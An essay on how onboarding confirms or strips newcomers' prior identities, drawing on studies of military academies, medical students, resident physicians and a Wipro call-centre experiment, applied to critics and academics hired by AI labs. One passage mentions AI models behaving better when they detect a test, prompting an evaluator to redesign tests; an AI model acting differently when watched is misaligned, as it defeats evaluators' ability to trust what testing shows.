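# Investiture and Divestiture: What Onboarding Does to the Prior Identities of Critics and Academics

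## Onboarding and the identities newcomers bring

Companies sometimes hire people known for criticizing them. These critics may keep objecting from inside the company, or their objections may turn, over a few years, into expertise that the company uses and no longer has to answer in public. Which of these happens has become a practical question at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies recruit from universities and have also hired some of the industry's outspoken critics.

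The ideas for thinking about how joining an organization affects a newcomer's prior identity come from research on organizational socialization that long predates the labs. Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns an organization's skills, norms and values and becomes a member. Employers usually call it onboarding.

Early work stressed values. Schein (1968), in *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, examined how a new member adapts to an organization's value system, and warned of the dangers of both nonconformity and overconformity. A definition from 1977, which Ellis and Bauer (2017) still use in *How Do We Get New Entrants ‘On Board’?*, seems more modest: the newcomer "acquires the social knowledge and skills necessary to assume an organizational role". The difference matters for a critic, because a reporter who has covered a company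 for ten years may know its values better than most of the staff do without sharing any of them. But *Who can afford to dissent at work?*, a study of employees who voice disagreement, also counts internalization as part of socialization, meaning that newcomers come to hold the organization's values as their own. Much of the worry about hired critics is that learning will lead to internalization without anybody deciding that it should.

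### Why the first months matter

Ellis and Bauer put the passage from outsider to insider at about a year, and report that the first 30 to 90 days are especially important. This is mainly because new employees do not know whether they will fit in, whether they can do the work or whether the boss will like them. Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, describes how entering an organization tends to make people anxious, and how they reduce the anxiety by making sense of the new place. In the process, experience contradicts and weakens some of the beliefs they arrived with, which the literature calls "unfreezing". Colleagues who already accept how things work there are best placed to help them make sense of it, so newcomers are most teachable when nearly everyone teaching them is an insider. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013) argue that entry is also when self-expression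 is most likely to conflict with the organization's control.

A well-known critic fits this picture only partly. She arrives with a worked-out view of the company and is probably surer of its faults than a new graduate would be. But she doesn't know who really makes the decisions, which of her objections colleagues raised years ago, or why those objections failed. To find out, she has to ask. Ellis and Bauer describe a 1993 study of 240 new staff accountants in which those who asked colleagues and supervisors more questions reported understanding the job better and feeling more socially integrated. This is a correlation, and the subjects were accountants rather than activists, but it suggests that a critic who questions colleagues to investigate her new employer may also be making friends there.

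Socialization also starts before the first day. Interviews and salary talks build what researchers call a psychological contract, the employee's beliefs about what she and the organization owe each other. Ellis and Bauer report that newcomers who think their employer has broken this contract can feel betrayed and angry. A company that recruits a critic by telling her it wants to be challenged adds that promise to her psychological contract, even if her written contract doesn't mention it.

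Insiders also change in response to newcomers, so a hired critic may shift the company's views as well as her own. According to Ellis and Bauer, half of senior people hired from outside do not settle in effectively within the first year. When a prominent critic leaves a lab after ten months, the ordinary difficulty of being a senior outsider is therefore a fair explanation, and the criticism may have had little to do with it.

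### Investiture and divestiture

Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, an MIT working paper that came out as a book chapter in 1979, proposed that the way an organization brings people in shapes how they go on to do the job. The theory has six paired tactics. *Learning the ropes*, a study of how the directors of medical residency programs take in new doctors, describes some of the pairs: newcomers may learn in a group or alone, and in a separate training program or by trial and error on the job. (Epstein counts seven, because she includes a pair about whether one early failure ends a person's chances of promotion.)

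The pair that bears on critics, investiture and divestiture, serves to "confirm or disconfirm the entering identity", in a phrase of Van Maanen and Schein's that Epstein quotes. A person's prior identity here means the skills, beliefs, loyalties, audience and public role by which others knew her before she joined. Investiture is onboarding that confirms this identity and puts it to use, while divestiture denies or removes parts of it and replaces them. *Divestiture in professional socialization*, a thesis on students entering business school, describes investiture as preserving identity and divestiture as transforming it.

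Epstein's case is a good example of investiture. She interviewed thirteen supervisors in the main engineering group of a computer firm, which she calls LINC. The supervisors looked for individualistic, creative engineers and then mostly left them alone. Engineers set their own hours and monitored their own progress, and one supervisor said that the group gave newcomers anything they wanted to do. A traditional monastery practices divestiture instead. Novices hand over their clothes and possessions, often take a new name, and follow a timetable that leaves little room for the person they were before. Military basic training uses some of the same methods.

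The LINC evidence is limited because it comes from supervisors and mostly records what they meant to do, although Epstein found many similarities when she compared it with a small set of newcomers' own accounts. LINC also hired for personality, and its recruits were rather alike. An employer has little trouble affirming recruits if it selects people who are easy to affirm, and the same could be true of a lab that chooses which of its critics to hire.

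Pure investiture or divestiture is probably rare. Epstein notes that any move is likely to involve some divestiture, because the work changes and the person may feel uprooted. Researchers disagree about which of the two produces more conformity.

### Three ways to take up a job

The theory describes how people behave after onboarding in terms of role orientation, which is how a newcomer takes up a job. Newcomers may accept the job as inherited (custodial), change how it is done (content innovation) or change what it is for (role innovation). Schein (1970) had already examined role innovation in *Occupational socialization in the professions*.

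A safety evaluator at a frontier lab, for example, tests new models for dangerous abilities and behavior before release. If her orientation is custodial, she runs her predecessor's tests, applies the same pass marks and sends the report to the same managers. With content innovation, she changes the methods. She might notice that models behave better when they detect a test, and rebuild the tests to look like ordinary use. Her report still goes to the same managers to inform their decision about when to release. With role innovation, she might go further and argue that her findings belong to the public, which would make it her job to inform people outside the company, or that she should have the power to stop a release and not only advise on it.

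These orientations do not correspond neatly to being a critic. A content innovator can be inventive, even a nuisance, and never ask whether the company should release the model at all. Role innovation can also serve the company's interests. An evaluator who turned safety testing into a sales service for nervous corporate customers would have changed the purpose of the job, but in a way no critic would welcome. Innovation after hiring is therefore weak evidence that someone is still a critic, and what she innovates about matters more.

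Epstein sets out another of Schein's distinctions, between three ways a newcomer may respond to an organization's norms and values. The newcomer may reject all of them (rebellion), accept all of them (conformity), or accept only the pivotal ones, which the organization cannot do without (creative individualism). Creative individualism suits some critics hired by an AI lab but not others, though newspapers may call them all critics of AI. Someone who thinks the lab tests its models too little can accept everything pivotal and argue about the rest for years, but someone who thinks no company should build such systems cannot, because building them is the lab's purpose.

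### What a newcomer brings

A prior identity includes skills, beliefs, outside loyalties, an audience and a public role, and a new job does not act on all of them at once. A researcher who tests chatbots for a consumer group, for example, might be good at finding the questions that make a chatbot give harmful advice. She might believe that companies release products too early, and feel loyal to her colleagues and to the people who have written to her about the harm they suffered. Journalists and legislative staff might read her reports, and she might be the person reporters call when a new model comes out.

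When a lab hires her, she uses her skills from the first week, and the lab is likely to praise them. An employment contract cannot change her beliefs, though new evidence and new colleagues might, slowly. Her existing loyalties remain, but they now compete with her attachment to a team she likes and, often, with her shares in the company. Her audience is much easier to lose, since a confidentiality clause can cut her off from it on the day she signs, before her beliefs have changed. She does not control her public role, because it depends on other people seeing her as independent, and they may stop even if she keeps saying exactly the same things.

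An employer can practice investiture and divestiture on the same person at the same time. A lab may confirm a researcher's expertise with a budget, a team and a title, but also require her to clear every public statement. Calling this arrangement "investiture" because the lab values her would overlook what happens to the part of her identity that made her a critic. It seems better to ask whether the job confirms, leaves alone or removes each part of a newcomer's identity.

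### Critics and academics

A person with a critic identity is known, to themselves and others, as someone who publicly judges an organization or industry from outside. The identity depends heavily on an audience and a public role. It also requires a target, and a critic who takes a job at the target is no longer an outsider. Any part of the identity that survives has to take a different form, such as argument inside the company or an agreed freedom to speak.

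An academic identity rests on the expectation of publishing openly, choosing one's own questions, and having outside peers judge the results, none of which requires an opponent. A professor of statistics can join a lab, publish as before, pursue her own problems, answer to the same journals, and remain an academic in every way she cares about. Secrecy, a research agenda that follows the product schedule, or a manager's rating in place of a referee's report would threaten that identity.

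Academics have also been through a similar process before. According to *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, management students' attitudes move away from those of business and toward those of the faculty. The habits an academic brings to a lab come partly from an earlier organization, which had years to instill them. That may make them harder to change than a critic's habits, which often don't come from an institution, though this is a guess.

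The two identities depend on different things, so a lab can sustain one without sustaining the other. Generous publication rules help the statistician a lot but do very little for a campaigner who wrote newspaper columns. A campaigner allowed to keep writing them might not care whether the lab ever publishes a paper.

Some newcomers are both critics and academics, which makes the effect of onboarding on them harder to judge. A professor might, for example, be known for peer-reviewed papers showing that a company's models treated some groups of users worse than others. Those papers were both her academic work and her criticism. If the company hires her and then reviews her drafts before publication, the review affects both identities. If it lets her publish freely but steers her toward other questions, she may publish as much as before while the criticism gradually disappears from her work.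 An outsider trying to judge how the job had affected her would need to look at the subjects of her papers as well as their number.

### Why a lab would hire them

The most obvious reason for an AI company to hire critics is that they have spent years learning to find faults in AI models, and the company would usually like to know about those faults before its customers do. Universities also train many of the researchers whom labs want, whatever those researchers think of the industry. A critic can tell a company what regulators and opponents are going to say, lend it credibility, and perhaps persuade other doubtful researchers that it is a tolerable place to work. The company may also hire a critic to stop her from criticizing it publicly.

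An observer can rarely tell these motives apart, because each leads to the same job offer and the people who approve it may have several among them. The motives conflict later, though. The critic's skill stays valuable to the lab even if she never objects to anything again, but her credibility soon loses its value, because her presence reassures outsiders only while they believe she would still speak up.

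## Divestiture in military and medical training

Much of the classic research on divestiture comes from places that take people in young and keep them for months or years, mainly military academies, boot camps and medical schools. No AI company could treat a well-known professor this way, but these extreme cases are still useful because the staff do openly, and in a fixed order, what an ordinary employer might do to a lesser degree without noticing.

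### How an academy makes a cadet

The best-known account of the process is *Asylums* (1961), in which the sociologist Erving Goffman described "total institutions", where many people in the same situation live and work together under formal administration, with little access to wider society. His examples included prisons, mental hospitals, barracks, ships, boarding schools and convents. He argued that a recruit arrives with a conception of himself supported by stable social arrangements at home. Entry removes that support and begins a series of humiliations. Goffman called this the mortification of the self and said it is often unintentional.

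The argument assumes that people need others to help maintain their sense of who they are. A man might be a foreman, a father and the best darts player in his pub, and he knows this partly because workmates, children and opponents treat him accordingly every week. If he sees none of them for a year, he will still remember these roles, but nobody around him will treat him as if he has them. *Total institutions*, a textbook chapter on Goffman, contrasts this loss of roles with acculturation, in which people move from one culture to another. Goffman's inmate goes from having many roles to having one, and may find ordinary life hard to manage when he gets home.

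Dornbusch (1955), in *The Military Academy as an Assimilating Institution*, had already described a milder version at the US Coast Guard Academy, based on his own time there as a cadet. The academy still calls its new cadets "swabs", and parts of the routine have changed little.

The process starts with separation from old ties. In Dornbusch's account, swabs could not leave the base or socialize with outsiders for their first two months. Families of the class of 2026 had 15 minutes with their sons and daughters after the oath before sending them off, according to The Day's *Coast Guard Academy welcomes 302 swabs for Day One*. Isolation has such a strong effect because it stops people from moving between their usual roles, such as employee in the morning and son or friend in the evening. Goffman called the result "role dispossession". He thought some of the losses were permanent, since a person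 may never make up the time for studying, courting or raising children.

The staff also remove signs of a recruit's outside status. Dornbusch describes uniforms on the first day, a taboo on discussing wealth or family background, and a ban on money from home even though cadets' pay was very low. Goffman lists photographing, weighing, fingerprinting, numbering and cutting hair among the practices of total institutions in general. A banker's son and a mechanic's son then look alike and have the same few dollars, so neither can win much respect except by doing well as a cadet.

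Newcomers then face some kind of ordeal. The most brutal form is what Goffman called a "will-breaking contest", in which staff punish defiance at once and keep raising the punishment until the newcomer gives in. His example is the writer Brendan Behan, whom a warder at Walton prison hit repeatedly until he said "sir". At the academy today, swabs face physical and mental tests, some with absurd time limits.

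*The Longitudinal Effects of Severity on the Socialization of Recruits* (Bulgarella, 1974), a dissertation on the US Marine Corps, found some support for the view that severe training increases recruits' liking for the organization. A common explanation is that people who have suffered to join something are reluctant to conclude that it wasn't worth joining. In any study of this kind, though, the recruits who hated the organization most may have dropped out before they could be surveyed.

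By this stage recruits have only each other and their instructors to rely on. In State of Connecticut's *Swab Summer has Happy Ending for 278 at Academy*, a swab from California recalls an order to make 38 beds in four minutes. The group took far too long the first time, then realized they had to work together. The instructors set the task, so they decide whether the group has done well. Dornbusch thought isolation itself helped turn young men of high and low status into a united group.

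After seven weeks the swabs receive shoulder boards that mark them as fourth-class cadets. The boards carry no stripes, so the new identity comes with a low rank and years of promotion to work for. Hardly anyone would care about the boards if the academy handed them out on the first day, but seven weeks later they are one of the few signs of respect a cadet can get. Jordan, in *Institutional (e.g. prison) settings and mental health*, quotes Goffman's words for the two halves of the process, "a leaving off" and "a taking on".

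### Does the old self really go?

These accounts are better evidence of what institutions do to recruits than of how recruits change inwardly. Dornbusch was a former cadet writing about a single academy. Goffman did his fieldwork at St Elizabeths, a mental hospital in Washington, where he spent his days with the patients and at first passed as an assistant to the athletic director. His general essay draws heavily on hospitals and prisons, where most inmates had not chosen to be.

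According to the campaign group Veterans for Peace UK, McGurk, Cotting and colleagues describe basic training as intense indoctrination and approve of it in *Joining the Ranks* (2013). The group writes that by the end of training a young person will obey every order, including an order to kill without hesitation. It is hard to see how anyone could know this about recruits who have not yet been in combat.

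Goffman was more careful, and devoted a whole essay to how patients got around the staff's assumptions about what they should do and be. For example, they used "free places", where light supervision let them act more independently. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* he also quoted the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan on a study of one large mental hospital, which found that patients were often released because they had learned not to show their symptoms. Cadets may likewise follow military customs without believing in them.

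In *Organisational Socialisation*, a thesis comparing British Army recruits with newcomers to a professional services firm, Thomas observes that until the 1960s researchers mostly assumed that organizations could mold newcomers as they wished. Later researchers described newcomers as much more active. Newcomers may therefore seem passive in the classic accounts of divestiture partly because researchers assumed they were.

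### Who enlists and what service does

If military training remakes people, some of the change should show up in personality tests. But people who join an army differ from people who don't even before training, a problem that also affects any judgment about people who join AI labs. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) used an unusually good setting, Germany, where young men had to serve for nine months, either in the military or, if they were conscientious objectors, in civilian service. Both groups therefore interrupted their lives at about the same age and for the same length of time.

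The researchers tested the men while they were still at school. Those who later chose the military already scored 0.29 standard deviations lower on agreeableness (roughly, warmth and cooperativeness), 0.14 lower on neuroticism and 0.15 lower on openness to experience, according to *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015). If the researchers had tested the men only after service, they could easily have mistaken these gaps for effects of the army.

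To separate the two, Jackson and colleagues matched future soldiers with civilians whose personalities had been similar before service. They retested the resulting 241 soldiers and 628 civilians after service, about two years after the first test. Both groups had become less neurotic, more conscientious and more agreeable, as people of that age usually do. They differed only in how much more agreeable they had become. According to *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012), agreeableness rose by 0.32 standard deviations among the civilians and 0.21 among the soldiers.

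The soldiers' agreeableness rose, but about a third less than the civilians' did. The headline of Washington University in St. Louis' press release, *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable*, could easily lead readers to think the army had made the soldiers less agreeable than they were before.

A subset of the men took the test twice more, at two-year intervals. The civilians' agreeableness kept rising while the soldiers' rose only weakly, and the gap was still there about five years after training, when many of the men were at university or in work. This suggests that the soldiers did not simply go back to normal when they returned to civilian life.

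But the effect is small. The two gains differ by about 0.11 standard deviations, well under half of the gap in agreeableness between future soldiers and future civilians while they were still at school. On these figures, selection into the army mattered more than the effect of service. Matching also accounts only for differences that the researchers measured. An objector had to go through a burdensome procedure to avoid the army, and he probably had stronger views about violence than a soldier with the same test scores.

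The comparison group raises another doubt, because many German men did their civilian service in hospitals and care homes, which could well have made them more agreeable. Jackson and colleagues could not tell whether something in military life held agreeableness back or whether the soldiers just missed experiences that would have raised it. Only the first explanation would look much like divestiture.

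Schult and Sparfeldt looked for the same effect in a national survey that included men from every type of school, but could not confirm it. Between 2005 and 2009, their 55 soldiers became slightly more agreeable and their 74 civilians slightly less so, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few men and only three questions for each trait, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the earlier sample, so it weakens the earlier finding but does not refute it.

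In *Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn began with 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians and tested them four times over 54 weeks, although the number taking part fell as low as 288. During 18 weeks of basic training, the soldiers' extraversion, conscientiousness, emotional stability and self-esteem rose more than the civilians' did. The rise in self-esteem seems to conflict with the idea that training works by humiliation. The conflict would be weaker if self-esteem fell in the early weeks and recovered once the recruits had earned their place, but comparing scores from before and after training cannot reveal a temporary drop.

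All three studies measured broad personality traits, not identity. A man's agreeableness score doesn't show whether he still thinks of himself as a carpenter, or whether his friends do. The studies make it unlikely that a few months of military service produces a wholly new personality, but they leave open whether it changes a person's loyalties or whose opinion he cares about, which are closer to what a critic might lose.

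### The fate of medical students' idealism

Medical students have far more freedom than military recruits. They can keep their names and friends, and they can quit. Sociologists nevertheless found something like divestiture among them.

Howard Becker and Blanche Geer's *The Fate of Idealism in Medical School* (1958) describes students they observed at the University of Kansas. The students arrived idealistic about medicine and wanting to help people. In their first year they discovered that they could not learn everything, so they worked out what the faculty would test and studied that. On the hospital wards, they were at the bottom of a hierarchy of clinical experience and had little responsibility for anyone's care. The faculty questioned them on technical details. They came to see patients largely as cases to learn from, and to an outsider they sounded cynical.

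Becker and Geer thought the students had only set their idealism aside, because little in their daily situation let them act on it. As graduation approached and the school's demands mattered less, the students began to talk about ideals again, in more professional terms. Where they had once wanted to help people in a general way, they now discussed what sort of practice would let them do good medicine and which working conditions would get in the way.

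At the medical school, the workload and examinations were enough to push the students' concern for patients aside. Nobody needed to humiliate the students, as the academy did, or forbid them to care. A school could produce this result even while its teachers sincerely hoped for the opposite. This mechanism is probably more relevant than the academy's to someone joining a company, since every employer sets deadlines and decides what to reward.

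The study covers only one school in the 1950s, and the observers had to infer students' ideals from what they said and did. Students about to graduate also have good reason to talk about their future practice, so some of the apparent return of idealism may only reflect a change in what they talked about. Because the study ended near graduation, it cannot show whether the ideals lasted through ten years of treating paying patients.

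Researchers have long described a decline in idealism during medical training. Morley, Roseamelia and colleagues (2013) start from this view in *Decline of medical student idealism in the first and second year*. Some earlier studies had found that the decline began in the third year of American medical school, so they tested whether it is already detectable in the first two.

In *Becoming a Physician*, McGee (2024) revisited a paper he had written in 1982 as a distressed fourth-year student and judged that medical socialization was largely the same forty years later. One doctor's judgment is weak evidence, particularly when he is assessing his own student paper, but it is a small reason not to dismiss the Kansas study as outdated.

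If Becker and Geer were right, a person can stop acting on a belief for years without losing it, and an observer during those years would wrongly conclude that the belief was gone. The medical students had a fixed date after which the faculty's approval mattered less, but a critic who takes a permanent job has no such date unless she resigns.

The idealism that came back may also not have been the same. A student who once wanted everyone to have a doctor, and now wants a well-equipped clinic with manageable hours, has learned something about medicine, but he may have dropped the part of his aim that was inconvenient for the profession.

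### Enriching, patching and splinting

In *Constructing Professional Identity*, Michael Pratt, Kevin Rockmann and Jeffrey Kaufmann (2006) studied residents (medical school graduates training in a specialty) in surgery, radiology and primary care over six years. They found that residents began to rework their identities when they noticed a mismatch between their daily work and who they thought they were, and that they dealt with this mismatch in three ways.

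The primary care residents mostly did work that fitted their expectations, and they enriched their existing identity with a deeper and more detailed idea of what being a primary care doctor meant. The surgical residents had a harder time, because they had come to operate and found themselves doing a great deal of paperwork and routine care. They patched their identity as surgeons with parts of the general physician's identity. They came to think of the surgeon as the most complete kind of doctor, and so no longer saw work outside the operating room as beneath them.

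The radiology residents had to learn a skill that their earlier training had barely prepared them for. While they were still bad at it, they relied on an identity from an earlier stage of training. Pratt and colleagues call this splinting, because the older identity protected the weak new one and the residents put it aside when they no longer needed it.

This was a qualitative study meant to build a theory, and each response occurred mostly in one specialty, so it is hard to tell how much the response depended on the mismatch and how much on the kind of person who chooses radiology. The study still improves on the simple view that an organization either keeps or removes what a newcomer brings, because it shows that the residents did much of the work on their identities themselves, using whatever older identities they had.

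Splinting makes it hard to tell from a hired critic's first year whether she will stay critical. Suppose a former investigative reporter joins a company's safety team. She doesn't yet understand the technical work, so in meetings she falls back on what she knows, asking blunt questions and keeping a reporter's notes. Her colleagues think she is as critical as ever. Two years later she is good at the technical work, no longer needs to act as a reporter, and stops. Her early bluntness was real, but it was a poor guide to what would last because she was relying on her old identity only until she had learned the new job.

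### Two hard cases for the concept

Some recruits want to be different people. A nineteen-year-old who has drifted through two jobs and dislikes what he is becoming might enlist because the advertisements promise a new man. Training replaces parts of his prior identity, so it is divestiture by definition. Yet it also confirms the wish to become a soldier that he brought with him, so he may enjoy the haircut that another recruit finds degrading.

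His consent matters morally and may affect whether he stays, but it is less clear whether it affects how much he changes. Heitz and colleagues found no evidence that soldiers' goals to change their traits affected how those traits developed. Wanting to become more conscientious is much narrower than wanting a new life, so this finding doesn't settle the matter. But it does suggest treating a newcomer's enthusiasm and the effect of the training as separate questions, even when the newcomer is a critic who is tired of fighting and glad to stop.

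The other hard case is a program that strips away one recruit's identity while confirming another's. Suppose a colonel's daughter and a punk guitarist enter the same academy. She already knows the ranks, is used to getting up early and has wanted to attend since she was ten. The ban on discussing family background means she can't mention her parent's rank, but most of the day confirms how she already sees herself. The guitarist has to cut his hair, leave his band and keep most of his opinions about authority to himself. Even if the academy treats them identically, its training is close to investiture for her and divestiture for him.

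Divestiture therefore depends on both the program and the person, and calling a whole academy divesting describes its average effect while obscuring differences among recruits. Less agreeable men were more likely to choose the German army, so armies may get a fair number of recruits whom military life already suits. In an office, too, the same rule can affect employees differently. If a company requires its press team to approve all public statements, an engineer who has never made one loses almost nothing, while a newspaper columnist could lose most of what she was known for.

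### What carries over to a senior hire

A company that hires a fifty-year-old critic can use hardly any of these methods. She goes home to people who knew her before, and she can read what her former allies are writing about her. Her books and old columns are still in circulation, and her new colleagues have probably read some of them, so nobody can treat her as a person without a past. She usually arrives alone, without a group of fellow recruits to share the hardship. Unlike a German conscript, she can also resign, though she may lose some shares.

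The critic's ability to leave protects her, but it may also put pressure on her. Unlike a conscript, who has no need to explain to himself why he is still in the barracks, a critic who stays for three years, through decisions she would once have condemned in print, may feel that she has to justify staying. She could do so by concluding that the company is better than she used to think. Because that might be true, it is hard for her or anyone else to tell whether she has learned something about the company or is rationalizing her choice.

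Milder forms of divestiture could still reach her. Goffman thought that every institution has "encompassing tendencies", which are strongest in total institutions, but an office can be quite encompassing without locked doors. If her colleagues eat together and see each other at weekends, and she is not allowed to discuss her work with anyone else, the opinions she hears every day will increasingly come from insiders.

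Losing her audience is the closest the critic comes to a cadet's separation from home. If Goffman was right that people need others to help maintain their sense of self, the loss matters even while her beliefs stay the same, because fewer and fewer people treat her as a critic. Nobody has humiliated her, and like the Kansas students, she has plenty of other work to do.

A colleague might also tell her over lunch that outsiders lack the facts, after she repeats an objection from one of her old columns. Casual remarks like this could influence her more than any official orientation. Thomas describes a 1983 study in which newcomers rated their colleagues as more available and more helpful than the formal activities the organization had planned for them.

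The remark is often correct, because outsiders do lack facts, and so did she. But it also devalues everything she said before she joined and the views of the people she used to work with, and it makes her a beginner who must learn from insiders what is true. Similarly, a swab's achievements at home count for little at the academy.

It would help her to ask which fact. Her colleague may be able to point to a test result that answers the objection, in which case she has learned something and should change her mind. If nobody can name a fact, and people make the same remark about every outside objection, the remark takes away the standing she had as an outsider without giving her any reason to think she was wrong. Her colleagues may not intend this.

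## Investiture and the affirmation of what recruits bring

When a hired critic repeats an objection from one of her old columns, a colleague could tell her that outsiders lack the facts, or he could ask her to explain the objection to the team, which might change a test in response. Asking her to explain is a small act of investiture, because it treats something she brought with her as valuable and uses it.

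*Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?* (Cable, Gino and Staats, 2013) quotes Van Maanen and Schein on building on "the skills, values, and attitudes the recruit is thought to possess already". The phrase covers values and attitudes as well as skills, and the words "is thought to" matter because a company affirms its own idea of the recruit, which may be wrong. If a lab hires a union organizer because she is good with people and puts her in charge of team-building days, she may feel that nobody there has understood her previous work.

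### Friendliness, pay and being left alone

Friendliness doesn't affirm anything particular about a newcomer if everyone gets the same treatment. Cable and colleagues cite both Disney's orientation course, Traditions 101, and military basic training as structured programs that give all newcomers one consistent message. Disney's trainers are presumably much nicer than drill sergeants, but they still teach newcomers to do things Disney's way. Investiture can also be cold. An editor who never asks a new columnist how she is, but prints every word of her attacks on the paper's advertisers, has affirmed more of her than a cheerful editor who cuts them. Similarly, a lab that says it welcomes a critic's views is only being friendly until the critic's job draws on those views.

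High pay shows how much an employer wants someone, but not why. A company could triple a columnist's salary on condition that she stop writing columns, in which case it would be paying for divestiture.

Being left alone is easier to confuse with investiture, because a newcomer whom nobody tries to change keeps her identity, at least for a while. But in the theory it belongs to a different pair of tactics. Epstein describes informal learning, in which newcomers succeed or fail without help, separately from investiture. Cable and colleagues complain that later researchers blurred the two by treating the individual approach as no program at all, partly because of a 1986 questionnaire that also moved investiture to the opposite end of the scale. They think a confused newcomer is more likely to be uncomfortable than inventive.

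At LINC, Epstein's computer firm, being left alone did amount to investiture, because the firm made use of its engineers' independence by giving them freedom. The same freedom would do little for a campaigner whose talent is getting two hundred people to turn up to a meeting, because she would have nobody to organize. A critic at a lab is in a similar position if she can write memos without interference but nobody reads them.

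### Old habits in a new place

If an organization confirms what people bring, they are likely to keep doing what they did before. John Van Maanen developed this idea in *Doing New Things in Old Ways* (1983), which treats a career as a chain of socialization, with each setting affecting how a person takes up the next. He used the term "culture of orientation" for the valued earlier setting whose habits a recruit carries into a new one. A welcoming entry lets recruits bring that culture with them, whereas a harsh one is partly an attempt to end its influence.

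One of his cases concerns business students at Harvard and MIT. Harvard put its first-year students into large sections that took their classes together, so they learned to work as members of a strong group with its own rules. MIT's students had more choice of courses and less of a shared student life. An employer who treats graduates of either school as future managers gives them little reason to unlearn what they picked up there, so they bring some of the school's ways into the organization, perhaps without the employer realizing it.

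His other case is the promotion of police officers to sergeant. The department treats a new sergeant as already fit for the rank, and he learns the work mostly by doing it. So although his duties change a good deal, he tends to supervise with the ideas about good police work that he formed as an officer.

A newcomer can therefore look innovative while doing what she has always done. A professor who joins a lab and wants to send her drafts to outside reviewers may seem radical to her new colleagues, even though her old department would have expected it. Imported habits are not always good, however. A campaigner may have learned to treat every company statement as a lie. That assumption was useful outside the company, but inside it would make her a poor judge of an honest test result.

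Van Maanen's fieldwork gives better evidence that habits carry over than of how much investiture contributes. The students who chose Harvard probably differed from those who chose MIT before either school taught them anything. The sergeant is also an imperfect model for a hired critic, because he still works every day with patrol officers, who keep reminding him how they see things. A critic who joins a lab alone leaves behind the people who shared her habits, even if the lab lets her keep those habits.

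### One hour at an Indian call center

Cable and colleagues ran an experiment on affirmation at Wipro BPO, an Indian company whose agents answer calls and chat messages from other firms' customers. Such call centers typically lost 50–70% of their staff every year. The work was stressful, and employers often expected agents to adopt a Western accent and attitude, so the job itself involved some divestiture.

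The researchers assigned batches of new agents who joined between November 2010 and January 2011 to three kinds of onboarding. The control group of 408 agents had Wipro's usual program, mostly skills training with some general information about the firm. The other two groups had the same program with an extra hour on the first day, and received two fleece sweatshirts and a badge.

In the personal-identity group (96 agents), a senior leader spent 15 minutes explaining how working at Wipro would let people express themselves. The agents then spent 15 minutes alone on a lost-at-sea exercise, ranking 15 items by their usefulness in a life raft. They thought about how their choices might differ from other people's. They wrote down three words that described them, what was unique about them that led to their best work, a time when they had acted as they were "born to act", and how they could repeat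 that behavior in this job. In the last 15 minutes, they introduced these "best selves" to their future work group. Their sweatshirts and badges carried their own names.

The organizational-identity group (101 agents) heard a senior leader and then a star employee talk about Wipro's values and why it was an outstanding company. They wrote about what would make them proud to work there and discussed their answers together. Their sweatshirts and badges carried the company's name.

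By May 30, 2011, turnover in the control group was 47.2% higher than in the personal-identity group, and turnover in the organizational-identity group was 26.7% higher. These are relative differences. Since 55% of all the agents had left by then, they imply roughly the following shares:

| Onboarding | Agents | Left by the end (approximate) | Customer satisfaction, compared with the personal-identity group |
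|---|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | 96 | 40% | – |
| Organizational identity | 101 | 51% | 5.6 points lower, not statistically significant |
| Usual program | 408 | 59% | 10.5 points lower |

The differences in turnover remained after the researchers adjusted for age, work experience, sex, location and customer account. At any given time, the rate of leaving was 91% higher in the organizational-identity group than in the personal-identity group, and 116% higher in the control group than in the personal-identity group. The organizational-identity and control groups did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that the hour spent on pride in the company reduced turnover.

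The satisfaction scores, which range from 0 to 100 and average 61, are weaker evidence because they come from callers on a single customer account and cover only 97 agents. They also include only agents who stayed long enough for customers to rate them.

The organizational-identity group makes this a much better test than a simple comparison with the usual program. Those agents also had an hour of attention, time with a senior leader and free clothes, so friendliness or gifts alone are unlikely to explain the personal-identity group's advantage. But the two sessions differed in more than whose identity they stressed, because the personal-identity group told future workmates about themselves and may simply have made friends sooner.

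The sample is also effectively smaller than the number of agents suggests, because Wipro usually took on agents in batches of 15 to 25. The 96 agents in the personal-identity group would have come from about four to six batches, so one unusually good trainer or close group of friends could have affected many of them at once. The batches were also spread unevenly, with 43 of the 101 agents in the organizational-identity group serving a customer at a site where neither of the other groups worked. Cable and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the turnover analysis using only the two accounts that had agents from all three groups, which eases the concern about uneven spread but not about the small number of batches.

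Keeping nearly one agent in five from leaving is a surprisingly large effect for a one-hour session. The result is worth taking seriously because it is based on actual departures rather than on what people said about their jobs, but the true effect could easily be smaller.

### The laboratory study and its data

Cable and colleagues ran a second study in a laboratory, mainly to find out why affirmation worked. Its results need much more caution because Francesca Gino led its data collection and analysis. After an 18-month investigation, Harvard Business School concluded that Gino had committed academic misconduct, according to The Harvard Crimson. In May 2025 the university revoked her tenure and ended her employment (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties with star*, 2025). Gino denies the fraud allegations and wants a jury to decide the matter (Ethier, *Francesca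 Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*, 2026).

The call center paper is not one of the four in which Data Colada, a blog run by behavioral scientists, publicly accused Gino of fraud in 2021 and 2023. But her coauthors, Daniel Cable and Bradley Staats, cannot vouch for the paper's laboratory data. Both reported that they never had access to the raw data on Many Co-Authors, a website where people who published with Gino state who collected and held the data. Cable added that they do not have the laboratory data.

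As published, the study involved 175 students at a university in the northeastern United States, who were told they were joining a research team for the day. One group answered questions about their best selves and designed a logo from their own names. Another read about the laboratory's values, wrote about what made them proud to belong to it and designed a logo for the team. A control group got a brief introduction and also designed a team logo. Everyone then worked on tasks that included entering survey data, and could return the next day to work another hour for $15.

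In the personal-identity group, 74% reportedly came back, compared with 55% of the control group and 54% of the organizational-identity group. They also made about 106 correct entries in half an hour, compared with 99 in the control group and 97 in the organizational-identity group. They rated statements such as "In this job, I can be who I really am" higher than the other groups did. Statistical analysis suggested that this feeling of self-expression explained at least part of the effect on their work, satisfaction and return rate.

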